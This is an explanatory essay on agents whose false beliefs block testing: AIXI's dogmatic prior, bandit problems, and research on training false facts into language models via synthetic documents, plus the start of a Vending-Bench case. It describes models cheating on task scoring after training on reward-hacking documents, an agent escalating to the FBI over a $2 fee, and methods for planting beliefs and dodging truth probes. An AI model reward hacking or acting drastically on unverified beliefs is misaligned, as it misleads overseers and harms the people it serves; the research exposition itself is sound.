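The same construction works for any computable policy π and for every environment at once. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives no further reward once the agent departs from π. Under the new prior, each original environment keeps a small fraction ε of its credence, and the remaining 1 − ε goes to its twin. If ε is 0.01, the agent is at least 99 per cent sure that departing from π will end all its rewards.

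Put values on a scale where 1 means the highest possible reward at every step. An original environment and its twin pay the same while the agent follows π, so moving credence between them doesn't change what the agent expects from following π. If it departs, it gets 0 in the twins and at most 1 in the originals, so

expected value of departing ≤ ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε.

The agent should therefore keep following π if it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε at 0.01, the agent with two buttons expects 0.5 from pressing left and at most 0.01 from pressing right.

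Both twins predict the result of pressing left equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. After a million left presses, the agent is as sure of disaster as it was at the start. Karpathy's extra articles also had a likelihood ratio of 1, but he could switch on the search tool. This agent can get informative evidence only by pressing right, which its belief gives it a compelling reason to avoid.

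Leike and Hutter stated the result as a theorem. For any computable policy π and any ε above 0, there is a prior that gives every computable environment positive probability and makes π's next action the only optimal one, provided that the agent has followed π so far and expects a value above ε from continuing. They called this the *dogmatic prior*, because the fear of "going to hell", meaning a reward of 0 for ever, makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. The agent may break away only when it expects so little from obedience that it has almost nothing to lose. (Their own proof uses a single extra environment that imitates the whole weighted mixture. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gave each environment its own twin, which also works when the agent considers a smaller set of environments.)

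The policy can be a bad one. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third digit right. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior will earn a third of the available reward forever, while random guessing would earn half. Watching another agent press the right button and prosper would not help either. Each twin would predict that observation as well as its original does, because the two differ only in the punishment that follows the agent's own departure from π.

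### Is the prior too contrived to matter?

Someone has to design a dogmatic prior, and a natural objection is that no sensible agent would start with one. AIXI is supposed to prefer simple environments. It seems unnecessarily complicated for an environment to behave normally until the agent presses the right button and then give it nothing forever.

But how simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it, or more exactly on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. For an agent that only predicts, the choice matters little in the long run. Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which AIXI extends to acting, makes only a limited number of extra mistakes if the language changes. Leike and Hutter showed that no such limit applies to AIXI. In a language that builds in the dogma, the twins count as simpler than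 the originals because they need shorter programs.

They agreed that such a language is unnatural, but found it hard to say what rules it out. One could require that a natural language be easy to translate into an ordinary one and back. But for a simple policy like "do nothing", translation is easy in both directions. With ε at 0.01, seven extra bits are enough to run ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine. Translating the other way takes little more than a description of the ordinary machine and a short description of the policy. Someone would also have to decide which language counts as ordinary.

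The same problem affects Hutter and Shane Legg's proposed measure of intelligence, which is an agent's average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if its own prior supplies the weights. But an AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when a different prior supplies them. With some choices of weights, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

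The theorem shows that a dogmatic prior can do damage even when an agent is open-minded and reasons exactly, but not that a real agent is likely to have such a prior. How extreme the starting belief must be to have this effect is a separate question, which a much simpler agent is enough to answer.

### How much suspicion is enough?

Suppose an agent has a safe option that pays 0.5 a step and an option it has never tried. The untried option pays 0.8 a step if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and one trial reveals which. Let p be the agent's credence that it is good, and N the number of steps left. Always taking the safe option earns 0.5N. Trying the other once, then keeping whichever turns out better, earns on average

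p × 0.8N + (1 − p) × 0.5(N − 1).

This is the larger amount when

N > 0.5(1 − p) / (0.3p).

An agent with a credence of only 0.001 that the option is good should try it if it has more than 1,665 steps left, because a bad result loses the agent half a unit once, while a good one adds 0.3 at every later step.

Now suppose that a bad trial also forfeits all later reward. The trial then earns p × 0.8N on average, which beats 0.5N only if p is above 0.625, however many steps there are.

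| Credence that the option is good | Steps needed if a bad trial costs one step | Steps needed if a bad trial forfeits everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 16 | no number is enough |
| 0.01 | 166 | no number is enough |
| 0.001 | 1,666 | no number is enough |
| 0.000001 | about 1.7 million | no number is enough |

An agent with a credence of 0.6 that the option is good will still never try it if a mistake would be permanent. This holds even if the agent runs for a billion steps and the option would have yielded a reward of 0.8 at every one. A credence of 0.375 that the option is bad is enough to prevent the test, so the agent doesn't need to be anywhere near certain.

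In general, the agent avoids the risk if its credence in disaster is above 1 − (safe reward / best possible reward), which here is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 37.5 per cent. If the safe option gave a reward of 0.75, a credence of just over 6 per cent would be enough to deter the agent. If it gave 0.1, the agent would take the risk unless its credence was above 87.5 per cent. The dogmatic prior follows the same rule with a best possible reward of 1, so Leike and Hutter needed a very extreme prior to keep an agent following a policy that gave almost no reward.

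Discounting can prevent the test even when mistakes do little harm. In this example, an agent that values each step's reward 1 per cent less than the previous step's always behaves as if it had 100 steps left. However long it lives, it never tries an option that it thinks has less than about a 1.6 per cent chance of being good. Leike and Hutter mention a class of problems in which a Bayesian agent always learns to act optimally. The agent avoids both obstacles in these problems because it can get back to any situation from any other and looks further ahead as time passes.

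The cautious agent is no more irrational than a walker who goes around a lake in case the ice breaks. But unlike the agent with the dogmatic prior, the walker can ask someone who knows the ice or watch another person cross. A false belief that keeps someone from testing it lasts only if they get no evidence against it from other sources.

### Shopkeepers who stop learning

Long before anyone proposed AIXI, economists studied sensible agents that stop learning. They call the general situation a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Bergemann and Välimäki's *Bandit Problems* describes it as a choice between *exploration*, trying each machine to find the best, and *exploitation*, playing the one that currently seems best.

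Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a shop's possible prices as the arms of a slot machine. The seller doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each price and can find out only by charging it. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, explain that Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to discover the true demand eventually. In general, the seller is not certain to discover it. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, give the modern form of the result. If an agent discounts the future and trying one option reveals nothing about the others, there is always some chance that the agent will settle for a worse option, even though it is choosing optimally given what it knows.

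A seller can also keep serving customers and learn nothing from them. In an example by Harrison and colleagues, the probability of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x, and the seller doesn't know which. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of exactly 1, so the seller can't learn which is right from a sale or a refusal at that price. If the seller is two thirds confident in the second formula and always charges the price expected to earn the most from the next customer, that price is exactly 1. The seller then earns an average of 0.5 per customer and stays two thirds confident forever. The best price would have been about 0.78 under the first formula, earning an average of 0.544, or about 1.33 under the second, earning 0.533.

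This seller is short-sighted, but Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that even a seller who plans ahead perfectly can get stuck at such a price if they discount future profits. A seller can avoid this cheaply, because a badly chosen price loses a little money and does no lasting harm. Harrison and colleagues proved that a seller who always stays far enough from the uninformative price approaches the truth exponentially fast. They also found two modified versions of the short-sighted rule that keep the total expected loss, relative to a seller who knows the true demand, below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

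### The hot stove effect

In both of these stories, the agent could get its false belief from a few unlucky experiences instead of starting with it. Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, not even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the *hot stove effect* after this idea. Learners repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they correct their mistake when an option seemed better than it is, but not when it seemed worse, because they stop trying it.

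Suppose one option succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. A learner tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher success rate so far. There is a 10 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.5) that the better option fails and the worse one succeeds. The learner then never tries the better option again, because its success rate stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. If the learner tries each option three times before choosing, the chance that the better option fails every time and the worse one succeeds at least once is only 0.7 per cent.

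The effect persists even if learners only sample an option less after bad results instead of avoiding it. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) describes a learner estimating the average payoff of an option whose payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. After a first average of 1, the ten new payoffs pull the overall average down to about 1/6, but after a first average of −1, the single new payoff pulls it up only to about −2/3. Bad first impressions therefore last longer than good ones. Across many learners, the mean final estimate is −0.141, and about 59 per cent of learners end up with a negative estimate.

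A learner who averages payoffs ignores how small the sample was. An exact Bayesian accounts for sample size, and Denrell proved that Bayesian learners as a group are right on average. But if they sample more when their first impressions are good, and if payoffs and priors are both normally distributed, most of them still end up with an estimate below that average, balanced by a minority with high estimates. So a majority of rational people could slightly underrate something even though each of them interpreted the evidence correctly.

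Psychologists have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Somebody who wrongly trusts a stranger soon learns of the mistake, but somebody who wrongly distrusts one avoids dealing with them and doesn't discover the error. Ordinary learning can also make people and organisations seem afraid of risk or unwilling to change, even when they have no such trait, because risky and unfamiliar options are the most likely to look bad at first. Denrell and March pointed out that this behaviour is often seen and that observers usually put it down to temperament.

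Denrell and March also found that learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, because the learner doesn't give up on an option so quickly. But the learner is then more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

### Making the agent explore

If a belief stops an agent from testing it, one solution is to make the agent run the test anyway. In 2013 Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, which adds periods of exploration to an agent like AIXI. At each step, there may be a gap between the value that the agent's policy will earn from then on and the value that the best policy could earn from then on. For BayesExp, the average of this gap over time shrinks towards zero in every computable environment, whatever prior the agent began with, although a dogmatic prior can make this take longer.

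Leike and Hutter doubted that this guarantee is worth having. BayesExp must sometimes take actions that, according to its own beliefs, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best policy still available, so an agent can satisfy it by forfeiting all later reward. In the example with the untried option, such an agent earns 0 a step, but it counts as optimal because the best policy from that point on would also earn 0.

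*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson introduced in 1933, is a more selective way to explore. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence in that hypothesis, and acts for a while as if it were true. Then it updates its credences and picks again. If the agent picks at every step and has a credence of 0.001 that the untried option is good, it will take about 1,000 steps on average to try it. A dogmatic prior with ε at 0.01 still leaves 1 per cent of the credence for hypotheses without the punishment, so the agent will eventually pick one of them and may depart from the policy.

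*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) shows that if the true environment is one of those the agent considers, the value of the agent's behavior converges to the best value still available. Leike developed this result in his thesis. He also studied *regret*, the total reward the agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, its regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step approaches zero.

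Without that condition, the result is much less reassuring. Suppose the untried option is bad and trying it once ends all future reward. The agent with a credence of 0.001 takes the safe option for about 1,000 steps, collects about 500 units of reward, then picks the wrong hypothesis and earns nothing ever again. A dogmatic agent would keep earning 0.5 per step. No exploration rule can protect an agent in both kinds of world, because a world where the untried option is safe and one where it is fatal look exactly alike until the agent tries it. The agent can safely tell them apart only with information from elsewhere, such as from a person who has already made the mistake.

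### Universal agents since 2025

Recent work on universal agents has mostly changed what the agents predict. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan, and notes that it must still explore enough to gather correct data about the world. The paper also claims that AIXI eventually behaves optimally whenever the true environment has a positive prior. This can't be true in general, because AIXI never presses the better button under the dogmatic prior, which gives every computable environment a positive probability.

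*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent called AIQI that has no hypotheses about environments. Instead, it uses a weighted mixture of possible forecasters to predict the total reward over a fixed number of steps after each action. But a forecast for an action the agent has never taken has to come largely from the mixture's initial weights, so dropping the hypotheses doesn't by itself remove the need to explore.

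*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of the world it predicts. The agent forecasts its own actions along with everything else, and can treat these actions as evidence about others who reason similarly. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that faces an exact copy of itself can take its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the copy will cooperate too. Such an agent could therefore learn about its surroundings from its own choices, which AIXI, as Hutter defined it, does not do.

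Meulemans and colleagues still discuss the dogmatic prior as a problem, and suggest reducing it with Thompson sampling. They prove that if each agent's hypotheses include the truth, a group of these agents will come close to a state in which each does what is best given its own beliefs. Those beliefs have to fit what the agents observe, but can be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

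## False facts trained into language models

Leike and Hutter knew what their agent believed at the start because they chose its prior. Nobody knows the starting beliefs of Gemini 3 or of a person who fears dogs, so we can only guess how much of their behaviour a false belief explains. Since 2025, researchers have been training chosen false statements into language models, then measuring how far each one spreads and what removes it. By asking the unmodified model the same questions, they can see which answers the training changed.

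### How researchers implant a fact

A language model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, billions of numbers that determine which words it is likely to write next. Training on a text adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text a little better. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to use this training to change what a model believes. In this method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of documents that all treat a false statement as common knowledge. The researchers then train a finished model further on these documents, as if they were more of its original training text. Afterwards the model usually behaves as if the statement were true, unless the statement is wildly implausible.

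In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) refined the method and tested the results much more thoroughly. They begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false statement is true. In one, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The description has to be detailed because a single false fact doesn't settle what else would be different. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, either the Earth's year would have a different length or something else would have to change to keep it the same.

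A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles. It proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them to better fit the description. The researchers generate 40,000 documents for each fact. Each document is about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the full set has 20 million tokens and costs about $80 to produce. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then train the model to predict all of this text except the markers. Without the markers and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the fact when nobody has asked about it.

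Wang and colleagues mainly intended the method for overwriting a model's dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, and for setting traps by giving a model a false belief that would lead it to reveal bad intentions if it had any. The method also works for statements that its users endorse. For example, Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents that express the values it wants Claude to have.

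### What counts as a deep belief

Wang and colleagues treated a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaved in accordance with it. This standard is easy to meet. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes a model that scored 100 per cent on all four of Wang and colleagues' measures after its instructions told it to pretend that the false fact was true. The post argues that even stating the fact in the instructions, without asking the model to pretend, doesn't make the model believe it in any sense worth caring about, so a measure that such a model can pass must be measuring something else.

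Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They looked for three properties. A belief has *generality* if the model uses it in tasks and reasoning that only indirectly involve it, and *robustness* if it survives the model's own scrutiny and other people's arguments. The third property is that the model's *internal representation* of the fact resembles its representation of statements it learned as true.

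The researchers compared synthetic documents with two other ways of changing what a model says. For the first, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions asserting the false fact, and they kept the set that worked best. The second, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly. It treats part of the network as a table of associations and rewrites one entry, for example so that "the capital of France" leads to "Rome".

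The researchers chose 24 false facts, in four groups, and implanted them one at a time, mostly into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| Group | Example of an implanted fact | Conflict with what the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the training text ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one event |
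| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The first group provides little evidence of how powerful the training is. The real events were often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a false version in which nothing happened was already more plausible to the unmodified model.

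### How far an implanted fact spreads

Early tests of knowledge editing mostly checked whether a model repeated the new fact. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues also tested for *ripple effects*, the changes that an edit should cause in closely related facts. For example, if an edit makes Rome the capital of France, the model should also change its answer about which river runs through the French capital. Answering takes two steps, from France to its capital and from the capital to its river, and a model can learn the first step without applying it in the second.

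Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model had absorbed the false baking temperature by giving it tasks further removed from the original fact. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The last task is a *Fermi estimate*, a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions. The false temperature could raise the estimate because hotter ovens would wear out sooner. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and skipped unclear cases.

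Models trained on synthetic documents used the implanted facts in all three kinds of question, although they often failed to apply the egregiously false ones to practical tasks. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Editing the weights directly mostly failed, because it changed one association without changing what followed from it.

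Training on varied documents made the model apply the false fact more widely. When the researchers replaced the 40,000 documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions, but it applied the fact much less often when answering indirect ones.

Some of what looks like inference may therefore be recall. One implanted fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked the model to estimate the tuition income of certain graduate programmes in psychology and finance, it answered $66 million and explained the demand for these programmes by citing a neuroscientist and a hedge fund, both of which came from the description it had trained on. A coherent agent would have to work out the consequences of a new belief for itself, but the documents had already stated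 many of them. The baking and gravity estimates are better evidence of inference, provided that no document discussed oven maintenance or distant planets.

Two other answers to the tuition question show that a model can mention a false fact without relying on it. A model that had the Fibonacci claim only in its instructions cited it and estimated $23 million. The model with directly edited weights never mentioned the claim and estimated $23.4 million. (These are single answers, so chance could also explain why the first model's figure was so much higher.)

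Models that were given the false fact only in their instructions did well overall on the tests of generality. Spread alone therefore doesn't show whether a model believes a fact or is just going along with it.

### How well it resists

In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues trained a language model on the opposite result, in which the amendment won by 52 per cent to 48. They then told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. The model still answered that the amendment had passed, whereas a model given the false result only in its instructions immediately gave the true one.

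Across the 24 facts, this warning barely lowered belief in the models trained on documents but lowered it substantially in the models that only had instructions. The same difference appeared when Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the false fact for four turns. The models trained on documents usually didn't concede, and often tried to convince Claude that the false fact was true.

The debates may partly measure how well a model resists bad arguments, which is normally a strength. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent argued that such a narrow win was unlikely to have changed the law immediately. But an amendment that passes narrowly still passes, and the opponent never cited the real result. A person with a true belief about the vote would have been right to ignore this argument.

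Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and had it write a chain of thought of up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. These switches tended to be towards the truth when the implanted fact was egregiously false and towards the falsehood when it was more plausible. In one case the model recalled that cakes are usually baked at 350°F, considered both temperatures and chose the implanted 450°F. Reasoning supplies no new observations, so it can correct a false belief only if the agent recalls something that conflicts with the belief and gives it enough weight.

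New evidence worked much better. When a web search in a simulated task returned a detailed account of the true version, the model's belief in the implanted fact fell sharply. But for most kinds of fact, the unmodified model abandoned the truth about as readily when a search result supported the false version, so the implanted facts were no more resistant to evidence than real knowledge. Unlike Gemini 3 with Karpathy's articles, these models mostly accepted the documents they were given.

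The model's prior mattered, as it does in Bayes' rule. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the unmodified model assigned to each false answer, and this accounted for around 60 per cent of the variation in how well the 24 facts took hold. Implausible facts also needed more varied evidence. The researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, repeating them to keep the total amount of training the same. The more plausible facts took hold just as well, but for one egregious fact the share of false answers dropped from 80 to 50 per cent.

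### Why connected facts are harder to dislodge

A model can give the same answer every time and still change it under slight pressure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as several other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent.

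They suspected that the answers which survived had more support from related knowledge. Somebody who knows a mathematician's career is harder to mislead about which post he held in 2012 than somebody who has memorised only that one fact. For each of 2,000 questions, the researchers collected about eight related facts and scored the model by

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers the related ones correctly. Suppose it always gets the main question right, gets three related questions right 90 per cent of the time and gets a fourth right 10 per cent of the time. Its score is about 0.52, although it answers the related questions correctly 70 per cent of the time on average. Multiplying the terms means that one badly known neighbour pulls the score down a long way.

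Facts with high scores held up better. Xu and colleagues took the questions that Qwen3 had answered with perfect consistency and compared the 35 per cent with the highest scores to the 35 per cent with the lowest. Under mild social pressure, the model's accuracy fell by 17.6 per cent on the high-scoring questions and 28.8 per cent on the low-scoring ones. For a version of the model that reasons at length, accuracy fell by 11.3 and 22.6 per cent. They also trained models to keep their answers steady across contexts, which made newly learned facts about 30 per cent less brittle than other training methods did.

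These facts were true, but the same support could protect a false one. An agent that believes a false fact and its consequences has many apparent reasons to reject a correction. Synthetic documents are designed to provide this support by presenting the false fact alongside causes, experts and applications.

### Telling the model that the documents are false

Language models can learn a false fact from documents that are labelled as false. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a stronger version, they also pointed out exactly which claims were false. The labels reduced belief in the egregious false facts but made little or no difference for the more plausible ones.

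When asked whether documents with disclaimers were trustworthy, the models recognized the disclaimers and answered no. Even without disclaimers, the original Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-made, yet it still came to believe them after training. Replacing the experts and institutions in the documents with more or less famous ones didn't change this, and neither did first training the model on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's description of how synthetic document fine-tuning works.

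The researchers did prevent the belief from forming when they trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with instructions that the facts were false and the model should pretend they were true. When they later removed the instructions, the model gave the true answers. They think this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

A Bayesian would give a document labelled as fake no more weight than the thousandth article from a suspected forger, so forty thousand of them should not have changed the model's beliefs. The model could make that judgement when asked, but training doesn't require it to.

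### Why training is not conditionalising

Training changes a model's weights by a rule that makes no mention of evidence. Let L(d) be the model's *loss* on document d, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts the document. The *gradient* ∇L(d) lists how much that loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. A simple training step of size η subtracts η × ∇L(d) from the weights. For small steps, the loss on some other text t then changes by about

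−η × ∇L(t) · ∇L(d).

The dot multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds the results. If training on either text would change the same weights in the same direction, training on one makes the model better at predicting the other.

In a coherent agent, by contrast, when credence in A changes and the conditional credences stay fixed, the change in credence in B equals the change in credence in A multiplied by P(B | A) − P(B | not A). That difference measures how much the probability of B depends on whether A is true, whereas the gradients measure how much two texts depend on the same weights. The two measures are often correlated, because related subjects tend to share words and concepts, but they don't have to be.

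An implanted fact can therefore come up in answers where it is irrelevant. Slocum and colleagues trained models on the false claim that a drug for motor neurone disease had done very well in trials. When the training data lacked the markers and ordinary web pages, models mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in health policy. When the researchers told models that their recent training had included something false and asked what it was, the models sometimes named the implanted subject, but they named it about as often when asked for something true. The training had made the models more likely to mention the subject, whether or not they treated the claim as true.

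A model can also fail to apply a learned fact where it is relevant. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as false. No single credence in the law is consistent with both answers. A coherent agent would either calculate with the inverse square law or defend the inverse cube law.

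Training generally has less effect on beliefs that are further from the training material. *What happens when you train models on false facts* tracked several categories of belief by measuring a Llama model's internal states, and the control beliefs stayed largely stable compared with the others. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes a similar pattern for political opinions. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further in meaning from the training material, though the training still affected their behaviour on a separate gender-bias task.

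Training sometimes changes a model's beliefs much more widely than the training material would suggest. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) describes narrow training that shifted a model's apparent beliefs about the era it was living in. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that models trained on documents about one false fact largely lost the ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the probability the models gave to "real" for 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. Coherent updating can't explain this result, because a claim about baking cakes is no reason to believe in an imaginary river.

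### A tag that makes any fact true

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a separate round of training for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever false fact they placed inside a tag in its instructions. They generated about ten thousand false facts and 200 to 500 documents about each. During training, every document came after a tag containing the fact it was about, so the model learned to write as though the contents of the tag were true. They then filled the tag with facts the model had never trained on.

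An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and didn't mention the tag or its instructions as the source. On simple questions, the unmodified model did this 9 per cent of the time. It usually rejected the fact or pointed out where it had come from. After training on 100 facts the figure was 65 per cent, and after 10,000 it was 86 per cent, so each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about ten percentage points. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably raised these figures. The figures also rose on false facts from two public collections, but were lower.

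When the tag contained a false fact, the model could use that fact in a debugging task, make up supporting details and dismiss the truth as outdated. On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, it behaved almost like a model trained specifically on that fact, except for events after its training text ended. But when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it retracted the fact more often than the specifically trained models did.

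In the terms used for Gemini 3, this training gives the model almost complete trust in one source. The model treats every fact in the tag the same way, which looks more like a habit of believing whatever appears there than a store of false beliefs. It stops believing a fact when somebody removes the tag.

The researchers also tried rewarding the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. It then matched the specially trained models on some tests. But they warned that they had trained the model on the same behaviour they were using to measure belief. A model could earn the reward by learning not to mention the tag, even if it didn't believe the fact any more deeply.

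### Looking inside the model

Since training can make a model produce any statement, some researchers look for signs of belief in its *activations*, the numbers its network computes while it processes and generates text. A *truth probe* is a simple statistical classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to label statements true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained one on ordinary general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. It usually classified the implanted version as true and the real version as false, except for the egregious facts.

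But the probe did the same for models that had the false fact only in their instructions, and those models stopped asserting it as soon as anyone challenged them. The probe seems to detect what a model is currently treating as true, which may not be what the model would keep asserting when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues also used a harder test, called adversarial probing, which trains the probe to catch implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model. The test also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on statements about 59 of these 60 subjects, labeled as actually true or false, and tested it on the remaining subject. If the model's activations contain any general sign that a statement is false, a probe trained this way has a good chance of finding it.

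The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training text ended and three of the five about events just before then. The researchers found no straightforward difference between these plausible falsehoods and real knowledge.

The facts that the probe did detect are harder to interpret. The probe relied partly on features linked to how normal or unusual a text is. These could reflect the style of the synthetic documents, which used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and have nothing to do with disbelief. The probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which looks more like a sign that the model represents implausible facts in the same way as hypothetical ones.

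Sutradhar and Roger used another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point towards. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the lens's output while the model answered. Many appeared when the original model dealt with a false fact. When a model had been trained on documents about one false fact, few appeared for that fact, but they still appeared for others. By this measure, their own model treated a false fact in the tag like a true one. The missing words are only moderate evidence of belief, because a model might register a falsehood in a way that this tool can't translate.

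### Is it belief or a performance?

One possible objection is that these models believe nothing and simply reproduce the text they trained on. One critic of Anthropic's method compared them to Communist Party members in the Soviet Union, who learned the official facts from *Pravda* and repeated them on the right occasions. The model may similarly have learned to state the false facts while still representing the true ones internally.

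Models trained only on documents about a false fact went on to assert it in conversation, apply it in computer code and defend it in debates. If a model were only reproducing text, the false fact should appear mainly in the kind of text it trained on, so these results rule out simple copying. The model could still be playing the part of somebody who believes the fact.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models were only playing a part by putting them in situations where giving the false answer would cause somebody real harm. Models instructed to pretend often dropped the pretence, at least for subtle facts and for events that happened before their training text ended. Models trained on documents kept giving the false answer much more often, like people who don't know that their advice is dangerous. Unlike models trained to pretend, they also didn't go back to the truth once the instructions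 were gone, which again suggests that they weren't playing a part.

When the false facts are plausible, this is good evidence that the model is not only pretending to believe them. The evidence is much weaker for egregious falsehoods, because the model often recognises them when it has to criticise a text, and the adversarial probe can detect them. The Soviet comparison may fit the inverse cube law quite well but the Kansas vote rather badly.

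Whether these models believe the false facts depends partly on what counts as a belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them is a reliable way to predict what it does. By that standard, the Kansas model believes the amendment passed, because assuming that it does helps predict how it will answer a question about abortion law. The standard gives no clear answer about the gravity model, because assuming that it believes the inverse cube law would lead to the wrong prediction when someone asked it to check a physics text. People can be just as inconsistent, like the patients Alexander described, who panicked even though they knew the dog wouldn't hurt them.

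Some evidence suggests that beliefs implanted this way also change what a model does when nobody is asking about facts. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to exploit flaws in how its tasks are scored. None of the documents showed how to do it. Depending on the training, the models then exploited such flaws more or less often than before. The researchers called these results preliminary, and a model might cheat more simply because its training documents discussed cheating. But that explanation works much less well for the models that cheated less, since their documents also discussed cheating at length.

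## AI agents running a small shop

Slocum and colleagues needed 40,000 documents to give a language model one false belief. A model that works on its own for days can also invent a false belief, and may act on it if it has an email account and some money. In two 2025 experiments, language models ran vending machine businesses, one simulated and one real. In both, a mistaken belief led a model to behave in ways that baffled the people watching.

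### A two-dollar fee becomes a crime

An AI *agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how well such agents run a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee to operate the machine. It found suppliers with a search engine, ordered products by email, and told a second program, which stood in for a human worker, to stock the machine and collect the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

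None of the individual tasks is hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it sold nothing and tried to report a crime to the FBI.

| Step | What the agent believed, inferred or did | Reasonable given what came before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Belief | Its order had arrived, because the expected delivery date had come | Partly. The supplier had given that date, but no email had confirmed the arrival |
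| 2. Action | It told the second program to stock the machine, and got errors because the goods weren't there | Yes |
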